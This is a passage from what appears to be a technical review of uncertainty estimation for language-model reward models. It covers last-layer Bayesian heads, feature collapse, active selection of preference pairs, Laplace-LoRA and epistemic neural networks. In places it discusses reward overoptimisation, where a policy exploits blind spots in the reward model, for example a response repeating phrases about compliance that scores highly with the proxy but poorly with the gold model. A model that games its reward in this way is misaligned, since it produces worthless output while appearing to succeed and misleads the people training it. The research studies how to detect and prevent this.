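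Suppose a feature is uncorrelated with the others and the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.2. Let $q$ be the mean squared difference in the feature's value between the two responses in a pair. The precision that matches the training loss is $n\lambda + 0.2\,nq$, while the published formula gives $\lambda + nq$. With $n = 62{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the published error bars compare with those that match the training loss as follows.

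| Mean squared difference $q$ | Published error bar relative to the consistent one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.0001 | 10 |
| 0 | 249 |

The error bars are less than half as long as they should be for features that vary a lot in the training pairs, and far too long for features that hardly vary. The multiplier can't correct both errors. Tuning $\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem either, because a value that regularises the weights well may not suit the error bars. The mismatch also grows with the dataset, and the last entry would be 522 on the 273,000 Tulu 3 comparisons.

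These distortions could have helped or hurt the linear head. Short error bars make more predictions count as confident, which often improves the ranking score, and long ones on unfamiliar features may prevent some confident mistakes. The good results are therefore stronger evidence for this particular method than for the Laplace posterior it approximates. Two simple changes would correct the distortions. One is to divide the penalty in the training loss by $n$ or use $n\lambda$ in the precision matrix, and the other is to restore the factors $p(1-p)$.

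### From error bars to trained policies

*RewardUQ* ran no policy training. Its stated reason is that reinforcement learning would make it hard to tell whether success came from good uncertainty estimates or from something else. As a result, the ranking score has no demonstrated connection with what developers want from the uncertainty.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), from the same group at ETH Zurich, used an ensemble of small-network heads on a frozen body to choose one pair of responses for each UltraFeedback prompt from the outputs of 30 language models. An AI judge supplied the labels. They then trained a fresh reward model and a DPO policy on each dataset, both starting from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The table gives the improvement over that starting model in the policy's mean score on four benchmarks and in the reward model's score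 on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench.

| How the rule chose each pair | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Widest interval for the win probability | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Best responses under two posterior draws | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best under one draw, worst under another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest gap that the error bars allow | +0.120 | +0.339 |
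| Judge's best and worst of all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair did not clearly improve the reward model over random choice, and it made the policy worse. Using Thompson sampling to pick two good responses produced a worse reward model and a worse policy than random choice, because it often paired two strong answers, which gave the policy little contrast to learn from. Rules that selected pairs for a large gap in quality did much better. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons were enough to train a policy that beat one trained on 60,000 random comparisons.

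The last two rows use no uncertainty estimate, and both produce strong policies. Pairing responses from a large Qwen model with responses from a small one gave the best policy and required no annotation, but a reward model trained on these pairs was far worse than one trained on random pairs. Asking the judge to score all 30 responses gave both a good policy and a good reward model. The uncertainty estimates mainly made it possible to find such contrasting pairs by judging two responses per prompt instead of 30.

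This result seems to conflict with that of Shen and colleagues, whose maximum-difference rule performed worse than D-optimality. Differences in set-up could explain this. Shen and colleagues could skip uninformative prompts, while Melikidze and colleagues had to take one pair from each prompt. The 30 models also produced responses of widely varying quality. And D-optimality measures how much a label reveals about the weights of a linear head, which has no direct bearing on what makes a good training example for DPO. Neither group tested D-optimal selection for policy training.

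Even selecting pairs with large gaps may not help when the policy writes its own candidate responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in online DPO, where each round collects labels on the current policy's responses. The selection rule chose the prompts whose responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. On models with up to 7 billion parameters, it did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. Its one clear benefit was with Gemma 2B on harmlessness, where some runs with random pairs lost much of their general ability. With one judge, the average change on standard benchmarks was −9.6 points for random pairs and +0.1 for active selection. The rule used no posterior over a reward head, so the result is stronger evidence against active selection in this setting than against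 last-layer uncertainty.

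## What a posterior on the head leaves out

In *RewardUQ*, the choice of body affected the results more than the choice of uncertainty method, but the error bar from a linear head includes no uncertainty about the body.

### The missing term

Let $\phi$ be the feature map, the function by which the body turns a prompt and response into the embedding $z$. If $\phi$ is uncertain as well as $w$, the law of total variance splits the variance of a reward $r$ into

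$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \mathbb{E}_\phi\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid\phi)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\phi\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid\phi]\big).$$

The first term is the variance with the feature map fixed, averaged over plausible maps. The second measures how much the mean reward changes between maps. A Bayesian last layer computes $z^\top H^{-1}z$ for the trained body alone and sets the second term to zero. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists this as a limitation of last-layer methods in general. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) adds that a variational last-layer classifier can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the learned features.

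The worked example, with $w_{\text{MAP}} = (0.88, 0)$ and $H = \mathrm{diag}(1.92, 1)$, shows how each simplification can fail. All embeddings are relative to a reference response, so a reward is a margin over the reference.

Suppose a new response gives the same advice four times in different words. One plausible body represents the repetition as detail and maps the response to $(0.9, 0)$. Another, equally plausible, represents it as padding and maps the response to $(-0.9, 0)$. The standard deviation is 0.65 under either body, but the mean rewards are 0.79 and −0.79, so the second term is 0.63 and the full standard deviation is 1.02.

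Now suppose a response is full of legal jargon, unlike anything the annotators compared, and the trained body maps it to $(0.9, 0)$ as if it were an ordinary, fairly detailed answer. The standard deviation of its reward is again 0.65. A body that kept the response distinct by mapping it to $(0.9, 1.5)$ would give 1.63. Both bodies give a mean reward of 0.79, so the mistake here is computing the first term for only one map. In principle, this mistake can also make an error bar too long, if the trained body gives a larger variance than the other plausible bodies.

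### Responses that share features

If the body maps two responses to the same embedding, they get the same reward and the same error bar. The difference $d$ between their embeddings is zero, so the margin has zero mean and zero standard deviation. The model therefore predicts even odds with no epistemic uncertainty, as if the two responses were known to be equally good.

More labels on this pair would not help, because a comparison with $d = 0$ adds nothing to $H$ and does not change $w_{\text{MAP}}$. The prediction stays at 50% even if a thousand annotators all prefer the first response. D-optimal selection would never choose this pair for labeling, because the label's predicted value is zero. Changing $\lambda$ or the error-bar multiplier makes no difference either.

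The problem is most serious in policy training, because the policy determines which texts the reward model scores. AdvPO and the variance penalties depend on a response only through its embedding. If the policy produces a bad response with the same embedding as a good one, the bad response gets the full reward and no extra penalty. An exact match is unlikely in 2,048 dimensions, but a near match is enough. If the body had mapped the legal response to $(0.9, 0.15)$, its standard deviation would be 0.67, barely more than if the body had made no distinction.

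### Why preference training can discard directions

The Bradley–Terry loss depends on an embedding only through $w\cdot z$. For one comparison, the gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)\,w$ with respect to the winner's embedding and $(1-p)\,w$ with respect to the loser's. Each training step therefore pushes embeddings only along $w$. In the worked example, $w$ has no formality component, so no comparison trains the body to separate formal from informal responses. Weight decay, if the developer uses it, shrinks the weights that compute formality.

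Pretraining pushes a language model to keep its features distinct much more strongly than reward training does, because a language model's output layer has a separate weight vector for each of tens of thousands of tokens, while a reward model has only one. That vector changes during training, but at any moment the loss does nothing to preserve the other 2,047 directions of a 2,048-dimensional embedding. Those directions survive if the pretrained body already had them and fine-tuning does little damage.

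A direction that predicted none of the past labels may still matter later. For example, people may well care about formality, even though none of the three comparisons tested it.

### Using the same comparisons twice

Bayes' rule gives a valid posterior over $w$ if the features were fixed before the labels came in. Fine-tuning the body and then computing $H$ from the same comparisons breaks this condition.

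Suppose annotators toss a coin to label each of ten pairs, and training can choose among 1,000 unrelated features. Each feature differs by $+1$ or $-1$, at random, between the two responses in a pair. There is an 86% chance that at least one feature matches all ten labels or reverses all ten, and either kind would predict them equally well. If training selects that feature, a Bayesian head with $\lambda = 1$ gives it a weight of 1.63 with a standard deviation of 0.65. The head then assigns 82% probability to its predicted label for the next pair, when the correct probability is 50%. A posterior that also covered the choice of feature would give this feature only about 3% of the probability, since so many others were available.

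A reward model trained for one pass over 60,000 comparisons has far less room to fit noise than this, but its error bars still treat the chosen features as given. Developers who want to fine-tune the body instead of freezing it can set aside some comparisons, train the body on the rest, and then fit the head and compute $H$ on only the held-out ones. This makes the posterior valid for the features the body ended up with, but it doesn't recover any directions the body has lost.

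### Tests with gaps in the data

The clearest experiments use small networks and leave a gap in the training data, where a good model should have wide error bars. In *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, Ober and Rasmussen (2019) trained networks with one or two layers of 50 units and fitted Bayesian linear regression to the features. Neural-linear models generally did well on ordinary test sets, but on the gap datasets, those with features from ordinary regularised training sometimes failed badly. They point out that nothing in this training favours features that are useful for uncertainty away from the data.

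They also trained the features to maximise the evidence, the criterion described earlier for choosing $\lambda$. One version trained this way was the worst method on the gap datasets, and another, with a prior on the noise variance and careful tuning, was by far the best. Every two-layer version did significantly worse on at least one dataset with reasonable default settings than with tuned ones.

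Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, objected to Ober and Rasmussen's use of the log-likelihood of test labels to measure success. A model can score well in a gap in the training data if it happens to guess the curve correctly, even if its error bars are far too narrow. In one of the paper's examples, two models had nearly the same test log-likelihood, but only one had wide error bars in the gap. The other scored slightly higher, so a developer who chose the regularisation by this score would have picked the wrong model.

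Thakur and colleagues instead measured how much the epistemic uncertainty changed between the region with data and the gap. The table gives the average change on six datasets. LUNA, their method, trains several linear regressors on shared features and penalises them when they extrapolate similarly. It then discards the regressors and fits the usual Bayesian head.

| Dataset and variable with the gap | Neural-linear | LUNA | Ensemble | Gaussian process |
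|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht, Froude number | +24% | +59% | +27% | +72% |
| Concrete, cement | −6% | +56% | +121% | +76% |
| Concrete, superplasticiser | +5% | +416% | +163% | +119% |
| Boston housing, rooms | −7% | −11% | −6% | −16% |
| Boston housing, low-status residents | −6% | +29% | +19% | −2% |
| Boston housing, pupil–teacher ratio | −4% | +61% | +40% | +18% |

The ordinary neural-linear model was clearly more uncertain in the gap on only one of the six datasets. LUNA uses the same kind of head, so its gains on five of them must come from the features. But LUNA's results were noisy (the 416% figure has a spread of 198 points), and its predictions in that gap were less accurate than the neural-linear model's.

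Regularisation removes features that would let predictions diverge in the gap, because these features require larger weights and don't improve the fit. Without regularisation, such features survive only by chance, and Thakur and colleagues found that the result varied from one random start to the next. In a follow-up thesis, *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Lorsung (2021) found the same inconsistency even with a wider prior on the head. A wider prior can't supply a distinction that the features don't make. The failure is not universal, though. On the one-dimensional version of the thesis's new benchmark, every method except dropout came close to a Gaussian process.

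### Training the body on the evidence

Maximising the evidence takes the head's uncertainty into account while the body trains, but Thakur and colleagues found that, with regularisation, it produced features as limited as those from ordinary training. They also claim to prove that, without regularisation, the features of a network with rectified linear units grow without limit. Multiplying every feature by $c > 1$ and dividing the head's weights by $c$ leaves the fit unchanged and reduces the prior's penalty on those weights.

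This proof is wrong for numerical ratings because it ignores the determinant term in the evidence. Larger features spread the model's prior predictions over a wider range, so any particular set of ratings becomes less probable. With a single rating of 1, one feature of size $c$, and prior and noise variances of 1, the evidence is the density at 1 of a Gaussian with variance $1 + c^2$, which falls towards zero as $c$ grows. Lorsung repeats the proof and prints the evidence with the opposite sign on the determinant term, which would make the evidence increase with feature size.

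For comparisons the evidence can favour larger features, and it also favours features that vary along a single line. It is the prior average of

$$\prod_i \sigma(w\cdot d_i).$$

The Gaussian prior gives $w$ and $-w$ equal density, and the probabilities they assign to the full set of labels sum to at most 1, so the evidence cannot exceed one half. It approaches one half only if all the difference vectors are very long and point in the same direction. If the vectors are long but mutually perpendicular, the evidence approaches a quarter for two comparisons and about one in a thousand for ten. A body flexible enough to fit the labels either way can therefore raise the evidence by making detail, formality and everything else vary together. Ordinary training neither encourages nor discourages variation in the other directions. The variational objective of Harrison and colleagues is a lower bound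 on the evidence, so it probably has a similar tendency, though noisy labels and short training runs would limit the effect.

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk made a related argument in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021). Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process on top of learned features and usually trains both by maximizing the evidence. They showed that the part of the evidence that measures fit becomes a constant once the overall scale of the function is set to its best value. They concluded that maximizing the rest mainly makes the data points as correlated as possible. In their experiments, training on the evidence could overfit worse than ordinary training, but a fully Bayesian treatment that included the network's weights could avoid the problem.

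Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), who include the method's inventors, reply in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* that the best scale depends on how well the features fit, so fit still matters. They add that the original argument would also have ordinary Gaussian processes learning nearly straight lines, which these processes don't do. Their algebra is correct, and the same caution applies to comparisons, where the preference for a single direction holds only as far as the body can still fit the labels. The reply doesn't show that training on the evidence is safe for very flexible features, and it lists pretraining the network and then freezing it as one of several reasonable options.

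### Feature collapse

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to nearly the same features as familiar ones. In their two-dimensional illustration, an unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both classes landed on top of the training data. Their heads were Gaussian processes, which are more flexible than a linear layer, but no head can separate inputs that have the same features.

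Their remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances, so that for some positive constants $a$ and $b$,

$$a\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x')\rVert \;\le\; b\,\lVert x - x'\rVert .$$

The lower bound prevents collapse and the upper bound keeps the features smooth. Layers that add a correction to their input, $x + g(x)$, satisfy both bounds if $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c$ below 1. Each layer then keeps two inputs at least $1 - c$ times their original distance apart.

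They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of objects and animals, and tested whether the uncertainty was higher on photographs of house numbers. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. One deep-kernel method scored 0.498 without the constraint, no better than chance, and 0.959 with it. Another rose from 0.876 to 0.958. Accuracy on familiar images was high throughout, at 93.6% to 95.7%, so it would not have revealed the collapse.

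The improvement overstates the constraint's effect because the constrained and unconstrained versions also used different architectures. The newer architecture already scored 0.932 with an ordinary output layer and no constraint. The guarantee against collapse also did not apply, because Van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit on each layer's stretching to 3 and some layers that shrink the image don't preserve distances. There is strong evidence that collapse can ruin uncertainty estimates, but weaker evidence for this remedy.

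They also show a related problem with any head that has a fixed number of features. With 1,000 training points, such a head had wide error bars in a gap in the data, but with a million points the error bars there were as narrow as on the data, because the points on either side had determined all the weights. In the worked example, if annotators provide a hundred times as many comparisons of the same kinds and the factors $p(1-p)$ stay fixed, the standard deviation for the collapsed legal response falls from 0.65 to 0.09, but for the version that the body kept distinct it falls only from 1.63 to 1.50. Collecting more of the same data therefore makes the consequences of collapse worse.

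### Do language models lose as much?

Large pretrained bodies probably retain many more distinctions than these small networks. Predicting the next word requires a model to represent tone, subject, language and much else, and freezing the body preserves whatever it represents. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) offers some evidence that reward models retain information their scores do not show. It uses sparse autoencoders, which express a network's internal activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders revealed a separable pattern that marks unstable preferences, so these preferences can be detected without retraining the reward model.

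Even with this pattern, the head's error bars are short for these responses if the training comparisons varied a lot along the unstable features, because $H$ is then large in those directions. The score can still be wrong there because it relies too heavily on those features, which is a different problem from having too little data.

Experiments with ensembles have been less encouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles on human comparisons of summaries. All members started from the same pretrained language model, but each had its own random final layer and weighting of the data. Fine-tuning changed every layer, so the spread of the members' rewards could include some uncertainty about the features. Gleave and Irving used models with 417 million parameters to choose 4,096 comparisons to label, each from 16 random candidates.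 Neither Thompson sampling nor choosing the pair on which the members disagreed most clearly beat random choice.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model trained on the full dataset, so that they knew the true probabilities. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. They suspect that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model are too similar, and suggest pretraining several smaller language models instead, which they did not try.

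The low correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even a perfect error bar gives only the typical size of an error, and actual errors vary widely around it. If errors are Gaussian and their true standard deviations typically vary by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, the correlation between the true variance and the squared error is only about 0.4. The failure to beat random selection is more direct evidence, but it comes from one narrow task. Melo and colleagues' rule, which also favoured unfamiliar prompts, later did better than random selection on Reddit summaries.

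Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, tested more directly whether varying the body helps. They compared three linear heads on one shared 7-billion-parameter body with three LoRA models, each with its own head and adapter. They expected the shared body to limit the diversity of the linear-head ensemble. In best-of-$n$ selection with up to 200 responses, the LoRA models and an ensemble of three separate reward models did best. After PPO, the policy trained with the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and the policy trained with the linear heads scored 4.20.

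That difference is small compared with the margins of error, which were 0.12 and 0.10. The two ensembles were also trained differently. For the LoRA version, the shared body was fine-tuned on one dataset before the adapters and heads were trained on another, while all parts of the linear version were trained together. More importantly, the main results used the average of the three rewards, so they measure whether averaging makes the score more accurate. A rule that subtracted a multiple of the spread did about as well as the average.

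Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues found no such advantage for separate bodies in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024). They trained policies with PPO for 15 epochs against reward models with 1.3 billion parameters, and used a larger reward model as the true reward. With an ordinary reward model, the true reward rose and then fell. Three linear heads on one body avoided much of this decline. They reached about the same true reward as three separate reward models, after one epoch of reward-model training instead of three.

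This could mean that uncertainty about the features is small. But if the separate models start from the same pretrained body, as Gleave and Irving's did, they may share errors that both kinds of ensemble would miss. Comparing the two kinds of ensemble cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) describes the improvements from last-layer ensembles as limited and extends the posterior to the LoRA weights. But it compares its method only with a point estimate, so its results don't show how much a posterior over the head alone would have achieved.

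### When the head may be enough

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) give the best defence of last-layer methods in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* They treated the network as linear in its weights near their trained values, and compared a posterior over the last layer with one over all the weights. The two gave about equally good uncertainty estimates on regression, image classification and a language task. For the language task, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews and measured how well the variance separated wrong predictions from right ones. The AUROC was 0.823 for the last layer and 0.842 for the full network, a difference within the noise. The last-layer method took a tenth of the time. Wilson and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves.

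Their theory covers randomly initialised networks and compares the two methods by their model evidence. The last layer does worse only when the data greatly outnumber the features. Reward models are often in this situation. UltraFeedback, for example, has about 30 comparisons for each feature of a 2,048-dimensional embedding. In experiments, the disadvantage disappeared once the networks were trained. But the evidence measures how well a model explains the labels it has, and Thakur and colleagues' argument implies that this is a poor guide to uncertainty where there is no data.

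The conclusion about features goes further than the experiments support. Both posteriors describe small changes around one trained network, so neither includes the very different feature maps that training might have produced from another starting point. Deep ensembles include such maps, and they performed best on the image tasks where Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues were able to run them. Older evidence is also open to dispute. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments by Brosse and colleagues (2020) as showing that last-layer methods perform about as well as full Bayesian networks, while *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* cites them as showing that last-layer dropout recovers only part of the benefit. In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) prove that their richer features never shorten the error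 bars, but longer error bars are not necessarily more accurate.

The case for a posterior on the head alone is strongest when the body is generic and frozen. If the true reward is known to be linear in the body's features, there is no uncertainty about the feature map, and the second term in the decomposition is zero. The head must still use the correct weights $p(1-p)$ and a sensible prior. Linearity is a strong assumption, because it implies that the body separates any two responses that people would value differently, including strange ones that only a heavily optimised policy would write. The weaker results of frozen generic features on helpfulness, described earlier, suggest that the assumption does not hold exactly.

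Developers can test part of this assumption with little effort by collecting responses that differ in some property, such as formality, and training a linear classifier to predict the property from the embedding. If the classifier fails, no linear head can represent a preference for or against that property. If it succeeds, they should also check how far apart the two groups are, because a classifier can succeed by using a difference too small to affect the error bar, like the 0.15 in the earlier example. If the difference is that small, rescaling the features so that each direction has similar variance across a broad sample of text would give it more influence. The policy's responses change during training, so developers would have to repeat the test on new ones.

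## Extending uncertainty beyond the linear head

If the body maps a good response and a bad one to the same embedding, no posterior over the head can distinguish them. Putting a distribution over weights inside the body as well can address this, but it takes far more computation. Some researchers therefore keep the uncertainty in the head and improve it by correcting the head's prior or by replacing the linear layer with many small networks.

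### Similarity measured by gradients

A small change $\delta$ in a network's weights changes the reward of a response by about $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to all the weights. If two responses have similar gradients, almost any small change to the network moves both rewards together, so evidence about one is also evidence about the other. The neural tangent kernel measures this similarity as the inner product of the two gradients. The gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is simply the embedding, so the kernel has two parts:

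$$k(x,x') = z\cdot z' + g_{\text{body}}\cdot g'_{\text{body}},$$

where $x$ stands for a prompt and response together. A Bayesian last layer uses only the first part. Using both gives a posterior over every weight near its trained value, and the variance of a reward has the same form as before, with $g$ in place of $z$. This posterior can separate responses that share an embedding, because the body's gradients also depend on what the earlier layers computed.

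The obstacle is the size of the gradients. For a body with two billion weights, storing one gradient difference for each of 62,000 comparisons would take about 500 terabytes.

### Correcting the head's prior

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues avoid most of this cost by predicting the body's gradients from the embedding. They fit a matrix $A$ by least squares on the training data,

$$\min_A \sum_i \lVert g_{\text{body}}(x_i) - A z_i\rVert^2,$$

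and replace $g_{\text{body}}$ with $Az$ everywhere. The kernel becomes $z^\top(I + A^\top A)\,z'$, which needs only embeddings. For numerical ratings with noise variance $v$ and a prior precision of 1, the covariance of the head's weights is then

$$\Big((I + A^\top A)^{-1} + \frac1v\sum_i z_i z_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

A standard last layer has $I$ in place of $(I + A^\top A)^{-1}$. The method is therefore an ordinary Bayesian last layer with a wider prior, and $A$ determines how much wider it is in each direction. Since $A^\top A$ has no negative eigenvalues, the prior and posterior variances are at least as large as in the standard layer in every direction, so the corrected error bars are never shorter than the standard ones, as the theorem states.

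The same change would work for comparisons. In the worked example, $H = \mathrm{diag}(1.92, 1)$, and the prior contributes 1 to each diagonal entry. If $A^\top A$ were $\mathrm{diag}(1, 3)$, the prior would contribute 0.5 and 0.25 instead. With the comparison weights held fixed, the standard deviation would rise from 0.72 to 0.84 for the weight on detail and from 1 to 2 for the weight on formality.

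Fitting $A$ requires a gradient for each training example used, and a random projection compresses each gradient to a manageable length. Once $A$ is fitted, each error bar takes no more computation than before. A random sample of the training data is enough, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that the sampling error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ examples, regardless of the full dataset's size.

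### What the correction gained

The method did well on the wheel task, where a rare large reward is hard to find. The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret from random choice, averaged over ten runs for the first two methods. The variational figures come from Harrison and colleagues' earlier paper.

| $\delta$ | Corrected last layer | Standard last layer | Variational last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
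| 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 1.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 2.60 | 5.30 | 2.54 |
| 0.95 | 4.70 | 12.10 | 4.82 |
| 0.99 | 21.80 | 55.80 | 24.44 |

The correction more than halves the regret of a standard last layer at every setting. But the variational layer, which trains the body and the head's posterior together, does about as well without any uncertainty about the body. At the hardest setting, its regret is higher by only about one and a half standard errors. So the standard layer's poor results are weak evidence that exploration needs uncertainty about the body.

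The wheel also favours wide error bars even when they are inaccurate, because wasting a trial loses far less reward than missing the large one. A standard last layer with a lower prior precision would also explore more, so it would be a useful baseline for testing whether the directions in $A$ matter or only the extra width.

The gains were smaller on unfamiliar inputs. For a model trained on red wines, the corrected error bars separated white wines from red ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the standard layer and 0.95 for the variational one. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.91 on house numbers and from 0.62 to 0.65 on CIFAR-100. Both increases are within about one and a half standard errors.

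The method also improved the likelihood of test data on all five regression datasets, though one of these gains looks unreliable. On Boston housing, the corrected layer had a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 2.62 using 40% of the data, compared with 2.78 for the standard layer, but it scored between 2.79 and 2.83 in a separate test of sample sizes. None of the experiments used a language model or a reward model.

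### What the projection still misses

The corrected error bar depends on a response only through its embedding, so it is still the same for any two responses with the same embedding. The legal response from the previous section, which the body mapped to $(0.9, 0)$, would have a standard deviation of 0.76 instead of 0.65, but so would any ordinary answer with that embedding. The full kernel could have distinguished them, but the projection discards the part of the gradient needed to do so.

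The correction also depends on the data used to fit $A$. If the training examples never vary in some direction, least squares leaves $A$ undetermined in that direction. A ridge penalty, which Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues used for the image experiments, sets $A$ to zero there, so the correction leaves the error bar unchanged where the data are missing.

They bound the remaining error by how much of the body's gradients lies outside the span of the embeddings, on both training and test inputs. In their networks, a few directions accounted for most of the kernel, so they infer that the part outside the span should be small. They acknowledge that the embeddings may not capture those directions. The approximation is also most likely to fail on responses unlike those used to fit $A$.

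### A posterior over adapters inside the body

Yang and colleagues had already put uncertainty inside the body in 2024. They trained a reward model with LoRA, which leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, an adapter of rank 8 has 32,768 weights instead of 4.2 million. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, fits a Laplace approximation over the adapter weights. The variance of a reward is

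$$\Lambda = g^\top \Sigma\, g,$$

where $g$ is now the gradient with respect to the adapter weights and $\Sigma$ is their posterior covariance. Two responses with the same embedding usually have different gradients, so their margin no longer has zero variance.

A posterior over the adapters takes considerably more computation than one over the head. An exact covariance matrix for that one adapter would have about a billion entries, so covering all the adapters requires a more compact approximation. Computing each error bar also requires a gradient through the body, whereas a last-layer error bar requires only the embedding.

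Yang and colleagues tried two penalised rewards, $r - c\sqrt{\Lambda}$ and $r - c\Lambda$, with an adjustable coefficient $c$. Their reward model had 70 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the training labels and the "gold" reward. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They ranked all $N$ responses to a prompt by the small model's score. The response ranked $i$ from the bottom is the highest-scoring of $n$ responses drawn at random with probability $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$, so a single set of responses gives an estimate for every $n$.

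With the point estimate, the gold reward eventually fell as $n$ grew. Both penalties did considerably better, and the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better than the standard-deviation penalty. Very large coefficients did more harm with the standard-deviation penalty. One possible reason is that all the candidates answer the same prompt and share its uncertainty. If this shared part has variance 25 and two responses add independent variances of 1 and 4, their standard deviations are 5.1 and 5.4, so the standard-deviation penalty barely distinguishes them. Their variances differ by 3, the same as without the shared part.

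In a later version of the paper, Yang and colleagues report that Laplace-LoRA also beat ensembles, that combining the two worked better still, and that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it reached the highest gold reward. They illustrate the problem the method is meant to prevent with an overoptimised policy that was asked for a company that gives back to the community and repeated phrases about compliance, integrity and quality for a whole paragraph. The small reward model scored this response 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9. Comparing Laplace-LoRA with a Laplace posterior over only the head of the same reward model would show how much of the improvement came from the adapters.

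### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, the epistemic index $Z$, and its output varies with $Z$ where the data do not determine the answer. Fixing $Z$ selects one plausible reward function, much as sampling a weight vector does for a linear head.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used this design at Google DeepMind for a reward model built on Gemma with nine billion parameters. At $Z = 0$, a small network reads the embedding and returns the point estimate. For each $Z$ from 1 to 100, the model adds the outputs of two more small networks:

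$$r(x, Z) = f_0(z) + f_Z^{\text{prior}}(z) + f_Z^{\text{trained}}(z).$$

The prior network has fixed random weights. The trained network learns from the comparisons, so it corrects the random prior where there are data and leaves much of it in place elsewhere. The added networks increase the parameter count by less than 5%.

Only training the point estimate updates the body, which stays frozen while the 100 trained networks learn. The resulting uncertainty covers non-linear functions of the embedding, unlike that of a linear head, but still excludes uncertainty about the body.

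All 100 networks also learn from the same labels, which probably makes them agree too closely on familiar responses. The effect can be calculated for a linear head with numerical ratings if each member starts from a random draw from the prior and is penalized for moving away from it. In a direction where the data multiply the precision by 100, the correct standard deviation is a tenth of the prior's, but the members' standard deviation is only a hundredth of the prior's. Adding separate random noise to each member's ratings would restore the correct spread. The distortion matters less for choosing queries than for reporting confidence, because the members still disagree most about unfamiliar responses.

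To choose a query, the policy generates 16 responses to a prompt. The reward model computes the win probability for each of the 120 possible pairs at every $Z$ from 1 to 100, and the pair whose win probability has the largest variance across $Z$ goes to the annotator. This variance is the epistemic term in the law of total variance. For a prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

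### How much did the head contribute?

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms. The offline algorithm collects all its labels on the starting policy's responses, then trains a reward model and a policy. The periodic algorithm repeats this process every 25,600 labels, using responses from the latest policy. The online algorithm updates both models after every 64 labels, and the full method also adds the epistemic network and uses it to choose response pairs. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched the offline algorithm's performance with 200,000.

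That tenfold saving comes from several changes. The online algorithm without the epistemic network was already much better than the offline one. It also needed a small positive constant added to every reinforcement signal. Without that constant, its performance collapsed after some number of batches.

The fairest test of the head compares the online algorithm with the full method. The full method did better, and Asghari and colleagues found that a non-linear head alone did not help the other algorithms, so the gain probably comes from the choice of pairs. They plot the gap but do not state what share of the saving it represents. The chosen pair also goes into the policy update, so part of the gain could come from training the policy on more varied responses. Testing a rule that picks dissimilar responses without estimating uncertainty would help separate these effects.

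The result is more encouraging than that of Melikidze and colleagues, whose policy got worse when they labelled the most uncertain pairs instead of random ones. Different training methods may explain this. Melikidze and colleagues trained their policy directly on the labelled pairs with DPO. Asghari and colleagues also trained theirs on pairs that the reward model had scored, such as the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, so the labelled pairs did not have to supply all the contrast between good and bad responses.

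The paper also predicts that a million labels would match a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold saving. This comes from fitting the win rate after $n$ labels with

$$1 - \tfrac12 (n/a)^{-b}$$

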